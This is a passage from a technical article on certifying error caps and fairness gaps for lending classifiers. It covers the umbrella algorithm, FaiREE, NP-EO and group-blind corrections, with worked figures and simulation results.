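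A real lender doesn't know these curves and has to set the cut-off from a sample. If it chooses the lowest cut-off that at most 5% of the defaulters in the sample exceed, the true error should be above 5% about half the time, because a measured rate is about as likely to fall below the true rate as above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, found this in 1,000 artificial datasets of 1,000 records each, drawn from the two curves above. Cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better. When they chose the cut-off by its error on a separate test set, about 30% of the classifiers still had a true error above 5%.

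### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues' solution works with any method that produces scores, hence the name "umbrella algorithm". The lender sets aside half of its class-0 records and trains the scoring model on everything else. It then scores the n held-out cases and sorts the scores from lowest to highest, t₍₁₎ to t₍ₙ₎. The cut-off is t₍ₖ₎, where k is the smallest rank for which

Σ C(n, j) · (1 − α)ʲ · αⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ, with j running from k to n.

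The lender approves applicants who score above t₍ₖ₎. With probability at least 1 − δ over the held-out sample, this rule's true main error is at most α.

To prove this, let c be the score that exactly a share α of all defaulters exceed. The true error is above α only if the chosen cut-off t₍ₖ₎ lies below c, which means that at least k of the n held-out scores lie below c. Each held-out score lies below c with probability 1 − α, independently of the others. The chance that k or more of them do is therefore the binomial sum above, which the algorithm keeps at or below δ. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution. The guarantee also holds when scores are tied, because the lender refuses everyone who scores exactly t₍ₖ₎, which can only lower the main error.

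The strictest cut-off available is the highest held-out score, with k = n. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)ⁿ, so the algorithm needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.05, the minimum is 59 cases, since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485. It is 29 for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and 45 for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. (The paper swaps the last two figures.) A lender with exactly 59 held-out defaulters has to refuse everyone who scores no higher than the best of them. On average it would approve only one in 60 defaulters, far below the 5% it was willing to accept, and the strict threshold would also turn away many good borrowers.

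Some datasets are too small to meet even this minimum. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, give the example of a lung cancer dataset with 181 patients, only 31 of whom have the rarer type. Their alternative method has no minimum sample size, but it assumes that the measurements in both classes follow bell curves with the same spread and correlations, so its guarantee is not distribution-free.

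With more data, the algorithm needs a smaller safety margin. The lender from the opening example approved 160 of 800 defaulters, or 20%. If the lender wants a cap of 10% at δ = 0.05, the algorithm selects rank 735 of 800, which leaves 65 defaulters, or 8.1%, above the cut-off. This is a safety margin of 1.9 percentage points below the cap.

The held-out defaulters must be independent draws from the population the cap is meant to cover. A lender normally observes defaults only among applicants it approved, and these defaulters tend to have higher scores than defaulters in general. A cut-off based on them would probably be stricter than necessary for the whole applicant pool, but the proof would no longer apply.

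Wrong outcome labels can also make the cut-off too strict. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, used the same two bell curves but assumed that 15% of recorded defaulters were really good borrowers. Those people have high scores and push the cut-off up. The cut-off that 5% of recorded defaulters exceed is 2.52, but only about 0.6% of true defaulters exceed it. The cap holds, but the lender refuses 70% of good borrowers instead of 36%. Yao and colleagues can recover part of this loss if an expert supplies a guaranteed lower bound on the label noise. Even an unbiased estimate of the noise isn't enough, because it will often be too high, which makes the corrected cut-off too low.

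### Average and high-probability guarantees

Split conformal prediction starts from the same sorted scores but usually produces a prediction set. It uses the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as its threshold. With n = 100 and α = 0.1, that is rank 91, while the umbrella algorithm uses rank 96 at δ = 0.05.

The two rules control different things. If a new defaulter is exchangeable with the 100 held-out ones, the new score is above the 91st with probability 10/101, or 9.9%, which is within the 10% limit. But this probability is an average over all the samples the lender might have drawn. The lender draws only one, and the true error of the resulting cut-off may be well above or below 9.9%.

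The error's distribution is known exactly. For scores without ties, the share of the whole class below t₍ₖ₎ has a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, a standard fact that Li and colleagues use throughout FaiREE. The conformal rule controls the mean of this distribution, k/(n + 1), while the umbrella algorithm controls its tail. The table compares the two methods for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Held-out defaulters | Number above the umbrella cut-off | Number above the conformal cut-off | Chance that the conformal cut-off's true error exceeds 10% |
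|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 2 | 43% |
| 100 | 4 | 9 | 45% |
| 500 | 38 | 49 | 48% |
| 800 | 65 | 79 | 48% |

A larger sample brings the conformal error closer to 10%, but the error is still almost as likely to be above 10% as below. An average guarantee may suit a firm that recalibrates every week and cares about its long-run error rate. An auditor who certifies one cut-off needs the high-probability guarantee, because an average over all the samples the lender could have drawn doesn't protect the people subject to that cut-off.

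### From one error rate to a gap

FaiREE applies the same reasoning to equality of opportunity. The algorithm sorts the scores of the held-out people who would repay, separately for the two groups. Suppose there are nₐ of them in group a and n_b in group b, and the lender sets each group's cut-off at one of its own scores, with ranks kₐ and k_b. Let Qₐ and Q_b be the shares of all qualified people in each group whom those cut-offs refuse. The gap in true positive rates is then the difference between Qₐ and Q_b. For scores without ties, both have Beta distributions that depend only on the ranks and sample sizes, so the lender can calculate the probability of an excessive gap without knowing anything about the scores:

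P(gap > τ) ≤ gₐ + g_b, where

gₐ = E[ Σ C(nₐ, j) · (Q_b − τ)ʲ · (1 − Q_b + τ)ⁿᵃ⁻ʲ ], with j running from kₐ to nₐ.

The sum counts as zero when Q_b is below τ. It is the umbrella algorithm's binomial sum with 1 − α replaced by Q_b − τ. Because Q_b is random, the sum is averaged over it. This average gives the probability that the refusal rate in group b exceeds that in group a by more than τ. Swapping the groups gives g_b. Li and colleagues estimate each average from 1,000 random draws.

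This bound can fail when many people share a score, although ties did not matter for a single cap. Li and colleagues present it as valid for any scores. If all qualified people in group a have the same score, a lender that sets the cut-off at that score refuses all of them, whatever the cut-off's rank. If the lender uses a middle rank in group b, it refuses about half of the qualified people there, so the true gap is about 50 percentage points even though the formula may give a probability near zero. Ordinary scorecards with round numbers produce many ties. A lender can fix the problem by adding a tiny random number to every score, both when setting the cut-offs and when making decisions.

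The candidate set contains every pair of ranks for which gₐ + g_b is at most δ. FaiREE estimates the overall error of each candidate and picks the one with the lowest estimate. To save time, it can restrict the search to pairs that resemble the best possible fair classifier, which leaves at most one pair for each score in one of the groups.

The failure probability δ applies to each pair separately, and it may not hold for the chosen pair because the lender uses the same records to certify the candidates and to choose between them. To cover the chosen pair, Li and colleagues' main theorem divides δ by the number of candidates, M, which can be in the thousands. With 1,000 candidates and an overall failure probability of 5%, each pair may fail with probability 0.00005. Alternatively, the lender can use FaiREE at the ordinary δ and have an auditor check the result on fresh records.

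Li and colleagues guarantee that the candidate set isn't empty if each group has at least

log(δ/2) / log(1 − τ)

qualified people in the held-out sample. For τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 that is 36 people per group. Demographic parity requires 36 applicants per group, and equalized odds requires 42 people in each of the four combinations of group and outcome.

These numbers are very small compared with the samples needed to certify a fixed model, because the lender can choose a model that is easy to certify. With 36 qualified people in each group, only two pairs of ranks meet the 5% limit. One pair puts both cut-offs at the highest score, which refuses all 72 qualified people in the sample and approves, on average, about 2.7% of qualified people in future. The gap is almost certainly small in this case because hardly anyone gets a loan. The other pair puts both cut-offs at the lowest score and approves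 about 97% of qualified people, along with any unqualified people who score above the cut-offs. Cut-offs nearer the middle need more data because a true positive rate is hardest to estimate precisely when it is near 50%.

Something similar may have happened in one of Li and colleagues' tests. On the German Credit dataset, the version for equalized odds was 70.2% accurate at a tolerance of 0.07, and the gap in true positive rates averaged 0.001. About 70% of the people in that dataset are good credit risks, so approving everybody would give about 70% accuracy and no gap in true positive rates.

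With moderate samples and a less demanding measure, FaiREE does much better. Li and colleagues generated datasets of 1,000 records with 60 inputs, many of them from distributions with frequent extreme values. They compared FaiREE with FairBayes, which estimates the most accurate fair classifier but has no finite-sample guarantee. For each method, the table gives the gap in true positive rates that 95% of trials stayed within, and the average accuracy.

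| Tolerance τ | Gap, FaiREE | Gap, FairBayes | Accuracy, FaiREE | Accuracy, FairBayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.073 | 0.265 | 62.1% | 66.3% |
| 0.12 | 0.115 | 0.297 | 65.7% | 65.6% |
| 0.16 | 0.157 | 0.316 | 66.9% | 64.6% |

At the strictest tolerance, FaiREE lost 4.2 points of accuracy to keep the gap within its limit, while FairBayes's gap was more than three times the limit. FairBayes's accuracy fell as the tolerance grew, which suggests it was fitting noise in the sample, because a looser limit should never make the best classifier worse. On the German Credit and COMPAS data, at a tolerance of 0.07, the 95% figure was 0.066 for FaiREE on both datasets, compared with 0.160 and 0.145 for FairBayes. FaiREE's accuracy on these datasets was within half a point of FairBayes's.

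### Capping the main error and the gap together

FaiREE controls the gap but not the lender's losses. A lender that equalizes true positive rates by lowering one group's cut-off may approve more defaulters than it can afford. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2023) presents a classifier, NP-EO, that limits both the main error, approving defaulters, to at most α and the gap in true positive rates to at most τ. Within those limits, it refuses as few good borrowers as possible. Each limit has its own failure probability, δ for the main error and γ for the gap.

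One of their examples shows how the limits interact. In both groups, scores center on 0 for defaulters and 4 for good borrowers. The standard deviation is 1 in group a and 3 in group b, so the score is less informative in group b. All four combinations of group and outcome are equally common. The cut-offs determine each group's refusal rate.

| Aim | Cut-offs | Defaulters approved | Good borrowers refused, group a | Good borrowers refused, group b |
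|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest mistakes | 2 for both | 13.8% | 2.3% | 25.2% |
| Main error of at most 10% | 2.56 for both | 10% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Main error and gap of at most 10% each | 3.20 for a, 2.53 for b | 10% | 21.2% | 31.2% |

Adding the fairness limit cuts the gap from 24 points to 10, almost entirely by refusing more good borrowers in group a. Group b is hardly better off than before. Equality of opportunity within a tolerance limits the gap without specifying which group's rate must change.

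Fan and colleagues prove that some pair of cut-offs meets both limits whenever the scores are continuous and satisfy a few mild conditions. Finding such a pair from a sample is harder, and they offer two algorithms for it. The more conservative one, NP-EO-OP, first applies the umbrella algorithm to the held-out defaulters in each group. The two resulting cut-offs are minimums, and raising either can only lower the main error. The algorithm then searches pairs of higher cut-offs taken from the sorted scores of the good borrowers. It keeps the pairs for which the estimated probability that the gap exceeds τ is at most γ, and from these picks the pair that refuses the fewest good borrowers in the sample.

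NP-EO-OP gives a finite-sample guarantee for the main error. If the lender uses δ/2 for each group and has enough held-out defaulters, the main error exceeds α with probability at most δ. For α = δ = 0.1, it needs 29 defaulters per group. The guarantee for the fairness gap holds only for large samples. The gap exceeds τ with probability at most γ plus a term that shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and the theorem doesn't give the size of that term for a given sample. The term arises because the position of the minimum cut-offs among the good borrowers' scores is random, and the algorithm approximates the effect of this randomness with a normal distribution. A lender that wants to certify the gap therefore still needs a separate audit.

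NP-EO-OP is also stricter than necessary, since it caps the main error in each group when only the overall rate has to be at most α. In a simulation with 800 defaulters and 1,200 good borrowers per group, and limits of 10% on both the main error and the gap, its main error averaged 3.8% and it refused 65% of good borrowers. The less strict algorithm, NP-EO-MP, lets one group's main error rise if the other's falls. In the same simulation, its main error averaged 8.1% and it refused 49% of good borrowers. A method that assigns a cost to each kind of error refused only 40%, but it exceeded the main error limit in 64% of trials and the gap limit in 33%.

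NP-EO-MP's guarantee for the gap has the same form as NP-EO-OP's, but its guarantee for the main error is weaker. The lender has to aim for a main error slightly below α, by an amount η, and the bound on the failure probability is δ plus several terms, including 2·exp(−nη²/32), where n is the number of held-out defaulters. With η = 0.01, this term alone stays above 0.05 until n exceeds a million. The bound holds at any sample size but is of no practical use to an ordinary lender, so the case for NP-EO-MP depends on its performance in experiments.

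The main experiment with real data used 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients, the same data in which Navya and colleagues partly reconstructed gender. Of these clients, 6,636 defaulted. Fan and colleagues set α = 0.1, τ = 0.05 and both failure probabilities at 0.1, with gender as the protected attribute. They trained random forests on a third of the records, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. (For NP-EO-OP they used δ for each group instead of δ/2.)

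| Method | Defaulters approved | Good borrowers refused | Average gap | Trials over the risk limit | Trials over the fairness limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 63.3% | 5.8% | 1.7 points | 100% | 0% |
| Umbrella algorithm | 8.8% | 70.1% | 5.0 points | 11.6% | 45.6% |
| NP-EO-OP | 8.1% | 71.9% | 2.2 points | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| NP-EO-MP | 8.8% | 70.1% | 2.5 points | 11.7% | 4.7% |

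The ordinary model easily met the fairness limit but approved nearly two thirds of the defaulters. Capping the share of defaulters approved, without regard to gender, raised the average gap to five percentage points, so a bank can create a disparity just by becoming more cautious. NP-EO-OP removed the gap while refusing only 1.8 percentage points more good borrowers than the umbrella algorithm, and NP-EO-MP removed it without refusing any more.

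The risk limit increased refusals of good borrowers far more than the fairness limit did. It raised the share refused from 6% to 70%, because these records don't separate defaulters from other clients very well. Fan and colleagues suggest that an established bank might accept this, but most lenders would probably choose a higher α.

NP-EO-MP exceeded the risk limit in 11.7% of trials, against a target of 10%. The excess is small enough to be chance. The umbrella algorithm, whose guarantee is exact, had nearly the same rate, and the main error in each trial was measured on a finite test set.

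### A cut-off for each group

FaiREE and NP-EO can both control the gap because they give each group its own cut-off. The score may also use group membership as an input. A group-blind model can't apply such a rule, because the lender would have to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

The umbrella algorithm doesn't have this problem, since it sets a single cut-off. It can also bound the gap between two groups' false positive rates for a blind model, provided the held-out records include group labels. The lender finds a cut-off for the defaulters in each group, using δ/2 each time, and applies the higher of the two to everyone. With probability at least 1 − δ, both false positive rates are then at most α, so they differ by at most α. To guarantee a five-point tolerance on predictive equality this way, the lender would have to approve no more than 5% of the defaulters in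 either group.

That method doesn't work for equality of opportunity, because capping approvals of defaulters doesn't limit how much the true positive rates differ. A lender can sometimes shrink that gap with a single cut-off, but will then refuse more good borrowers. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the lowest shared cut-off that meets both 10% limits is about 3.61. It refuses 40% of all good borrowers, compared with 26% for separate cut-offs.

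## Adjusting a model that cannot see group membership

A lender that cannot see group membership has few ways to narrow a gap in true positive rates if it uses a single cut-off. It has more ways if the cut-off can vary with the applicant's other inputs. Hou and Zhang derived the most accurate rule of this kind, along with an algorithm that learns it from data and a finite-sample guarantee for the result.

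### The best blind rule

Let η(x) be the probability that an applicant with inputs x would repay. Refusing this applicant is a mistake with probability η(x), and approving is a mistake with probability 1 − η(x), so approving instead of refusing lowers the expected number of mistakes by 2η(x) − 1. With no fairness limit, the lender should approve whenever that number is positive.

An approval also affects the gap. Group a's true positive rate is the share of all applicants who belong to group a, would repay and get approved, divided by pₐ, the share who belong to group a and would repay. Let ρₐ(x) be the probability that someone with inputs x who would repay belongs to group a, and define p_b and ρ_b(x) in the same way for group b. Approving everyone with inputs x then adds to the gap (a's rate minus b's) in proportion to

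φ(x) = η(x) · [ρₐ(x)/pₐ − ρ_b(x)/p_b].

The lender therefore has a budget problem. Each approval earns 2η(x) − 1 in accuracy and uses up φ(x) of the permitted gap. If λ is the price of a unit of gap, the best rule approves an applicant when

2η(x) − 1 > λφ(x).

No rule with a gap of at most τ is more accurate than this one. Suppose group a has the higher rate and the lender has set λ so that the gap is exactly τ. The rule approves everyone for whom 2η(x) − 1 − λφ(x) is positive, so no other rule has a larger total of that quantity over the people it approves. A more accurate rule would therefore have a gap larger than τ. If the unadjusted rule already meets the tolerance, λ is zero.

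In effect, φ predicts the applicant's group from the other inputs. It is positive when they suggest group a, negative when they suggest group b, and close to zero when they reveal little. λ sets the strength of the correction. In the opening example, 35% of all applicants are in group a and would repay, and 25% are in group b and would repay. With λ = 0.1, an applicant needs a repayment probability above 54% if their inputs suggest group a with 80% probability, and above 44% if they suggest group b with 80% probability. A group-aware lender with the same λ would use cut-offs of 58% for group a and 42% for group b. The blind rule makes the same kind of correction, but a smaller one when the group prediction is uncertain.

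The starting cut-off of 50% gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, which few lenders would do. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for any ratio of the two mistakes' costs, in both blind and aware versions. The aware version replaces the blind version's probability of group membership with a one or a zero, and also uses the group to predict repayment.

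### Choosing the correction from data

The lender doesn't know η or φ, so it splits its records into a training part and a calibration part. It estimates both functions on the training part, using any method, and chooses λ on the calibration part. Both parts need group labels.

The algorithm first measures which group the unadjusted rule favors. It then increases the correction λ against that group from zero and stops at the smallest λ for which the measured advantage is at most τ − m, where m is a safety margin (Hou and Zhang's ε_α). In a group-aware model, the advantage shrinks steadily as λ grows, so bisection finds this value. In a blind model, the advantage can rise again as λ grows, so Hou and Zhang recommend a grid search, although they used bisection in their experiments and report that it worked well.

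The algorithm tries many values of λ on the same records, so the margin m has to hold for all of them. As λ increases, the decision for any one applicant changes at most once, when λ passes (2η(x) − 1)/φ(x). The family of rules therefore has a Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of at most 2, the same as the age ranges discussed earlier. For a family this simple, a standard theorem gives an m such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured gap is within m of the true gap for every λ at once.

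The fairness theorem builds on this bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds a λ and the finished classifier's gap is at most τ, provided that

τ ≥ 2m + e,

where e measures how often, and how badly, the estimate of φ points to the wrong group. The 2m is there to prevent overshooting. Just before the algorithm stopped, the measured advantage was still above τ − m, so the true one was above τ − 2m. The correction therefore can't have turned a large advantage for group a into an equally large one for group b. This step also requires that no group of applicants changes decision at exactly the same λ, which a lender can ensure by slightly perturbing its estimates.

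For a group-aware model e is zero, but for a blind model it is unknown because it depends on the true φ. The quality of the group prediction affects whether a suitable λ exists, but not whether the guarantee is valid, because the uniform bound holds for any estimates of η and φ that are independent of the calibration records. An auditor who has those records can take whatever λ the lender chose, measure the absolute gap, add m, and certify if the total is at most τ. If the lender's estimate of φ is poor, the correction will reduce accuracy more than necessary, or no λ will pass, but the probability of a false certificate will still be at most δ.

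### What blindness costs

A group-aware lender never needs a large λ. When λ equals the favored group's pₐ, which is 0.35 in the example, that group's cut-off reaches 100% and the lender refuses everyone in it. For a blind lender, Hou and Zhang prove only that λ is at most 1/τ, which is 20 for a five-point tolerance, and they show that some populations require a λ of that order.

This happens when the inputs are only weakly informative about the group. Suppose φ always lies between −0.1 and 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the correction then moves the cut-off by at most half a percentage point, and refusing an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying would take a λ of at least 2. Inputs this weak can produce a gap of at most five points, so the lender faces the problem only if its tolerance is below that. It then has to overturn many sound decisions to remove a small gap.

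The theory measures lost accuracy as the finished rule's error rate minus that of the best blind rule with the same tolerance. Up to a constant factor, the loss is at most

|λ|·m + e_Y^(1+γ) + (|λ|·e_φ)^(1+γ),

where e_Y and e_φ are the largest errors in the estimates of η and φ, and γ is larger when fewer applicants lie close to the cut-off. The first term is the price of the safety margin, the second is the ordinary cost of predicting repayment imperfectly, and the third comes from the errors in φ. λ multiplies both fairness terms, so a strong correction magnifies small errors. The bound also requires some technical conditions, and it leaves out the case where the unadjusted model's gap is very close to τ.

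No algorithm can do much better. Let N be the total number of records and d the number of inputs, and let

r_A = N^(−β_A/(2β_A + d)) and r_Y = N^(−β_Y/(2β_Y + d)),

where β_A and β_Y describe how smoothly the group and repayment probabilities vary with the inputs. These are the rates at which the best possible estimates of the two probabilities improve. For any blind algorithm that keeps its fairness promise on every population, there are populations where it loses, up to a constant,

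|λ|·min(N^(−1/2), τ) + (|λ|·r_A)^(1+γ) + ((1 + |λ|)·r_Y)^(1+γ).

The corresponding bound for a group-aware algorithm is just r_Y^(1+γ). The upper and lower bounds for blind models match, apart from logarithmic factors, unless τ is smaller than about 1/√N.

The rates r_A and r_Y shrink slowly. With a smoothness of 2 and five inputs, halving either takes about 23 times as many records, and with 20 inputs it takes about 4,100 times as many. If τ is smaller than r_A, the lower bound stops shrinking, so every blind algorithm with this guarantee loses a fixed amount of accuracy on the least favorable population, though a particular lender may do much better.

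The bounds also don't measure the accuracy lost by not seeing group membership, because they compare a blind rule with the best blind rule, which is less accurate than the best aware one. In Hou and Zhang's main simulation, at a tolerance of 0.08, the best blind rule had an error rate of 26.3%, and the best aware rule 16.1%. The rules learned from data had error rates of 31.2% and 18.3%, so the blind one lost 4.9 points to estimation and the safety margin, and the aware one lost 2.2. Part of the ten-point difference between the best rules is unrelated to fairness, because group membership also helps predict the outcome in this simulation.

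### How large the proved margin is

For equality of opportunity, the margin in the theorem is the sum over both groups of

72·√(2·log(4e²)/n) + √(log(4/δ)/(2n)),

where e is now the base of the natural logarithm and n is the number of qualified people from that group in the calibration sample. The second term is the Hoeffding margin for a single fixed model, and the first is the cost of covering every λ. With 1,000 qualified people per group and δ = 0.05, the second terms add up to 0.09 and the first terms to 11.85. The margin is therefore about 12, while no gap can be larger than 1. A margin of 0.05 would take about 57 million qualified people per group. The theorem also requires τ to be at least 2m, so a five-point tolerance would need about 228 million.

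Hou and Zhang acknowledge that they did not look for the tightest margin. Their theoretical result is that m doesn't depend on the distribution and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but a lender can't use the formula as it stands.

A simple argument that is not in their paper gives a much smaller margin. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality from one threshold to all of them. If an auditor measures the share of n independent values above a threshold, the chance that this share is off by ε or more at any threshold is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Each applicant has a switching point, (2η(x) − 1)/φ(x), calculated from the estimated functions. If φ(x) is positive, the rule approves the applicant only while λ is below the switching point. If φ(x) is negative, it approves only while λ is above it. A group's true positive rate is therefore the sum of two shares, each defined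 by a threshold, and the inequality applies to each. (Applicants with φ(x) = 0 get the same decision at every λ, so they can join either share.) With two groups there are four shares, so each gets a failure probability of δ/4, and the margin is

m = 2·√(log(8/δ)/(2nₐ)) + 2·√(log(8/δ)/(2n_b)).

At δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.20 with 1,000 qualified people per group, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 16,000 per group. A large lender could gather that many, but a fixed model needs only 3,500 per group for the same two-sided margin.

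### What the experiments show

In their experiments, Hou and Zhang replaced the proved margin with √(log(1/δ)/n), where n is the total number of qualified people in both groups. They explain that the proved margin may be too conservative in practice. However, the theorem does not cover the replacement, so the experiments tested a method without a finite-sample guarantee.

The main simulation ran 100 times, each time using five inputs with bell-shaped distributions and 1,000 records for training, 1,000 for calibration and 5,000 for testing. The comparison methods were the fair plug-in rule (FPIR) of Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, and a method by Chen, Klochkov and Liu that modifies decisions with bias scores (MBS). Neither has a finite-sample guarantee. For blind models, the table gives the average error rate and the gap that 95% of the repetitions did not exceed.

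| Tolerance τ | Gap, new algorithm | Gap, FPIR | Gap, MBS | Error, new algorithm | Error, FPIR | Error, MBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.091 | 0.202 | 0.157 | 31.2% | 27.2% | 27.8% |
| 0.14 | 0.126 | 0.253 | 0.196 | 28.6% | 24.3% | 25.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.198 | 0.308 | 0.274 | 25.3% | 22.1% | 22.4% |

The rival algorithms keep the average gap near the tolerance, so a lender that runs one of them once has a good chance of exceeding the tolerance. They also make fewer errors, but mostly because they allow larger gaps. The new algorithm with a tolerance of 0.20 had almost the same 95% gap as FPIR with a tolerance of 0.08, and its error rate was 25.3% instead of 27.2%. At similar 95% gaps, it does about as well as MBS but, unlike MBS, gives lenders roughly the gap they asked for.

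The 95% figure of 0.091 exceeds the tolerance of 0.08 by 1.1 percentage points, which noise in the test sample could explain. The sample contained about 600 qualified people from the smaller group, so a gap measured on it has a standard error of about two points. These estimates are approximate because the shares that the paper lists for the four combinations of group and outcome add up to 109%.

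It can't explain the results of a second simulation, which used only 500 calibration records. At tolerances of 0.08 and 0.11, the 95% gaps were 0.137 and 0.134. The margin was about ten points, so the algorithm's target for the measured advantage was below zero at the stricter tolerance, and τ was far below the minimum of 2m that the theorem requires.

The test on real data used the Adult Census records of 48,842 people, with gender as the protected attribute and income above $50,000 as the outcome. Training, calibration and testing each used about a third of the records, again with 100 repetitions.

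| Tolerance τ | Gap, new algorithm | Gap, FPIR | Gap, MBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.059 | 0.116 | 0.083 |
| 0.06 | 0.077 | 0.126 | 0.091 |
| 0.08 | 0.109 | 0.132 | 0.130 |
| 0.10 | 0.120 | 0.133 | 0.132 |

The new algorithm exceeded the tolerance by 1.7 to 2.9 points. Each test sample held only about 600 high-earning women, compared with 3,400 high-earning men, based on the shares that Lipton and colleagues list for this dataset. (Their table swaps the shares for the two sexes.) The standard error of a measured gap is again about two points, and a rough calculation suggests that test noise added about 1.5 points to each figure.

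The rest of the excess is probably real. The margin was 2.8 points because the formula pools about 3,900 high earners of both sexes. But the sampling error of the gap depends mainly on the women, and accounting for this would raise a one-sided 95% margin to about 3.7 points. Error rates were close to 15% for all three methods at nearly every tolerance. The aware version was no more accurate than the blind one, so blindness caused almost no loss of accuracy on these data. There was also little to correct, since the average gap was below ten points even at the loosest setting.

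### Cheaper ways to certify the result

A lender can avoid needing a margin that covers every λ by settling on one candidate and having an auditor test it on fresh records as a fixed model. But if that candidate fails, testing another on the same records requires a correction for multiple tests.

The alternative is to test a short list of λ values. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) provides a general method for choosing a model's settings with a finite-sample guarantee. For each λ, the null hypothesis is that the error rate is above its limit. The developer calculates a p-value for each hypothesis and applies a procedure that keeps the chance of any false rejection within δ. All the values whose null hypotheses are rejected are certified together, so the developer may pick the most accurate of them, even by comparing their accuracy on the same data.

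The simplest such procedure is the union bound. Fixed-sequence testing does better if the developer can guess which settings are most likely to pass. It tests the settings one at a time in an order chosen beforehand, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad setting only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Any order is valid as long as the developer chooses it without using the calibration data.

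For a blind lender, the error rate in question is the gap. The method doesn't require it to fall steadily as λ grows, which suits blind models. If the measured gap g is below τ, Hoeffding's inequality for the difference between two rates gives the p-value

exp(−2(τ − g)² / (1/nₐ + 1/n_b)).

The lender could use its training data to find the λ with the smallest expected gap, start there, and move step by step toward zero, where accuracy is usually higher. It would then use the last value that passed.

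The table compares the margins at δ = 0.05. The last three rows use this one-sided test, which needs fewer people than the 3,500 quoted above.

| What the margin covers | Margin with 2,000 qualified people per group | Qualified people per group for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Every λ, as proved in the theorem | 8.4 | 57 million |
| Every λ, by the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality | 0.142 | 16,200 |
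| 20 values of λ, union bound | 0.055 | 2,400 |
| Any number of values in a fixed order | 0.039 | 1,200 |
| One final candidate | 0.039 | 1,200 |

With 2,000 qualified people per group and a five-point tolerance, the union bound over 20 values can't certify anything, because its margin is larger than τ. Fixed-sequence testing certifies a λ if its measured gap is at most 1.1 points. Even if the first λ in the order removes the gap completely and both true positive rates are 80%, it passes only about 63% of the time. If it fails, the lender gets no certificate. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting from several points in the order and dividing δ among them, which protects against one bad starting point but widens every margin.

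Their method can also enforce several limits at once. A blind lender could require each λ to pass one test for the gap and another for the share of defaulters approved, both at level δ. NP-EO sets the same two limits but requires data on each applicant's group.

### More groups and other kinds of decision

Hou and Zhang extend their algorithm to more than two groups by giving λ one component per group. Corrections can now go in many directions, so the algorithm can no longer search for the smallest sufficient one. It instead picks the most accurate rule on the calibration data among those whose measured gap is at most τ − m. The main part of the margin grows roughly with the square root of the number of groups. In this version the gap is the largest difference between any group's rate and the overall rate, so two groups' rates can differ by up to 2τ.

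Rules of the same form appear in other recent work. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) covers several protected attributes at once, such as race and sex. It also covers fairness claims that compare rates by ratio as well as by difference. Its correction is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the applicant belongs to each group. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) treats decisions with more than two outcomes, such as approving an application, refusing it or referring it to a person. Its rule adjusts the score for each outcome and picks the outcome with the highest adjusted score, breaking ties at random if necessary.

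These results describe the best rule for a known population. Song and colleagues study when ordinary training would find that rule. Developers usually replace error counts and gaps with smooth substitutes that a computer can minimize, and an unsuitable pair can lead to the wrong rule even with unlimited data. Song and colleagues give a condition on the two substitutes' slopes at zero that prevents this, and show how to meet it with common choices such as the logistic loss. A model trained this way still needs a certificate, because the condition does not limit the gap that a finite sample will produce.

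### Whether the correction brings the group back in

A rule that corrects for φ(x) treats people according to how much they resemble a group. Lipton and colleagues object to all methods that use the protected attribute in training but not at decision time, arguing that such methods do indirectly what the law forbids. Where redundant encoding lets a blind rule copy a group-aware one, they see no reason for courts to view the blind rule more favorably. Developers also have an incentive to add inputs that predict the group but not the outcome, because such inputs make the correction more effective.

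When the inputs reveal the group only partly, the correction misses some of the people it is meant to help. With λ = 0.1, the example lender refuses a group b applicant who has a 52% chance of repaying but whose inputs look like group a's, and approves a group a applicant who has a 46% chance but whose inputs look like group b's. With a stronger correction of λ = 0.5, the lender refuses everyone whose probability of being in group a, given their inputs, is above 87.5%, including people who are certain to repay. A lender that could see group membership would never need a λ that large here.

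Lipton and colleagues found similar effects in about 9,000 real applications to a master's program in computer science. Admission rates for men and women differed by less than one percentage point, so the researchers created a bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other inputs predicted gender only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59. A blind correction turned 43 admissions in the test half into rejections, and five of those applicants were women whose records resembled men's. The correction raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71% to at most 78%. Separate cut-offs for men and women raised it to about 100%, with accuracy less than one percentage point below that of the blind correction. The blind method they tested is an approximation, so the best blind rule might have done better.

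The mathematics supports their description of what such rules do. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, study numerical predictions, such as an interest rate, under demographic parity. They recount an earlier result by Divol and Gaucher that the best blind prediction "implicitly infers" the group through the quantity

P(a ∣ x)/pₐ − P(b ∣ x)/p_b,

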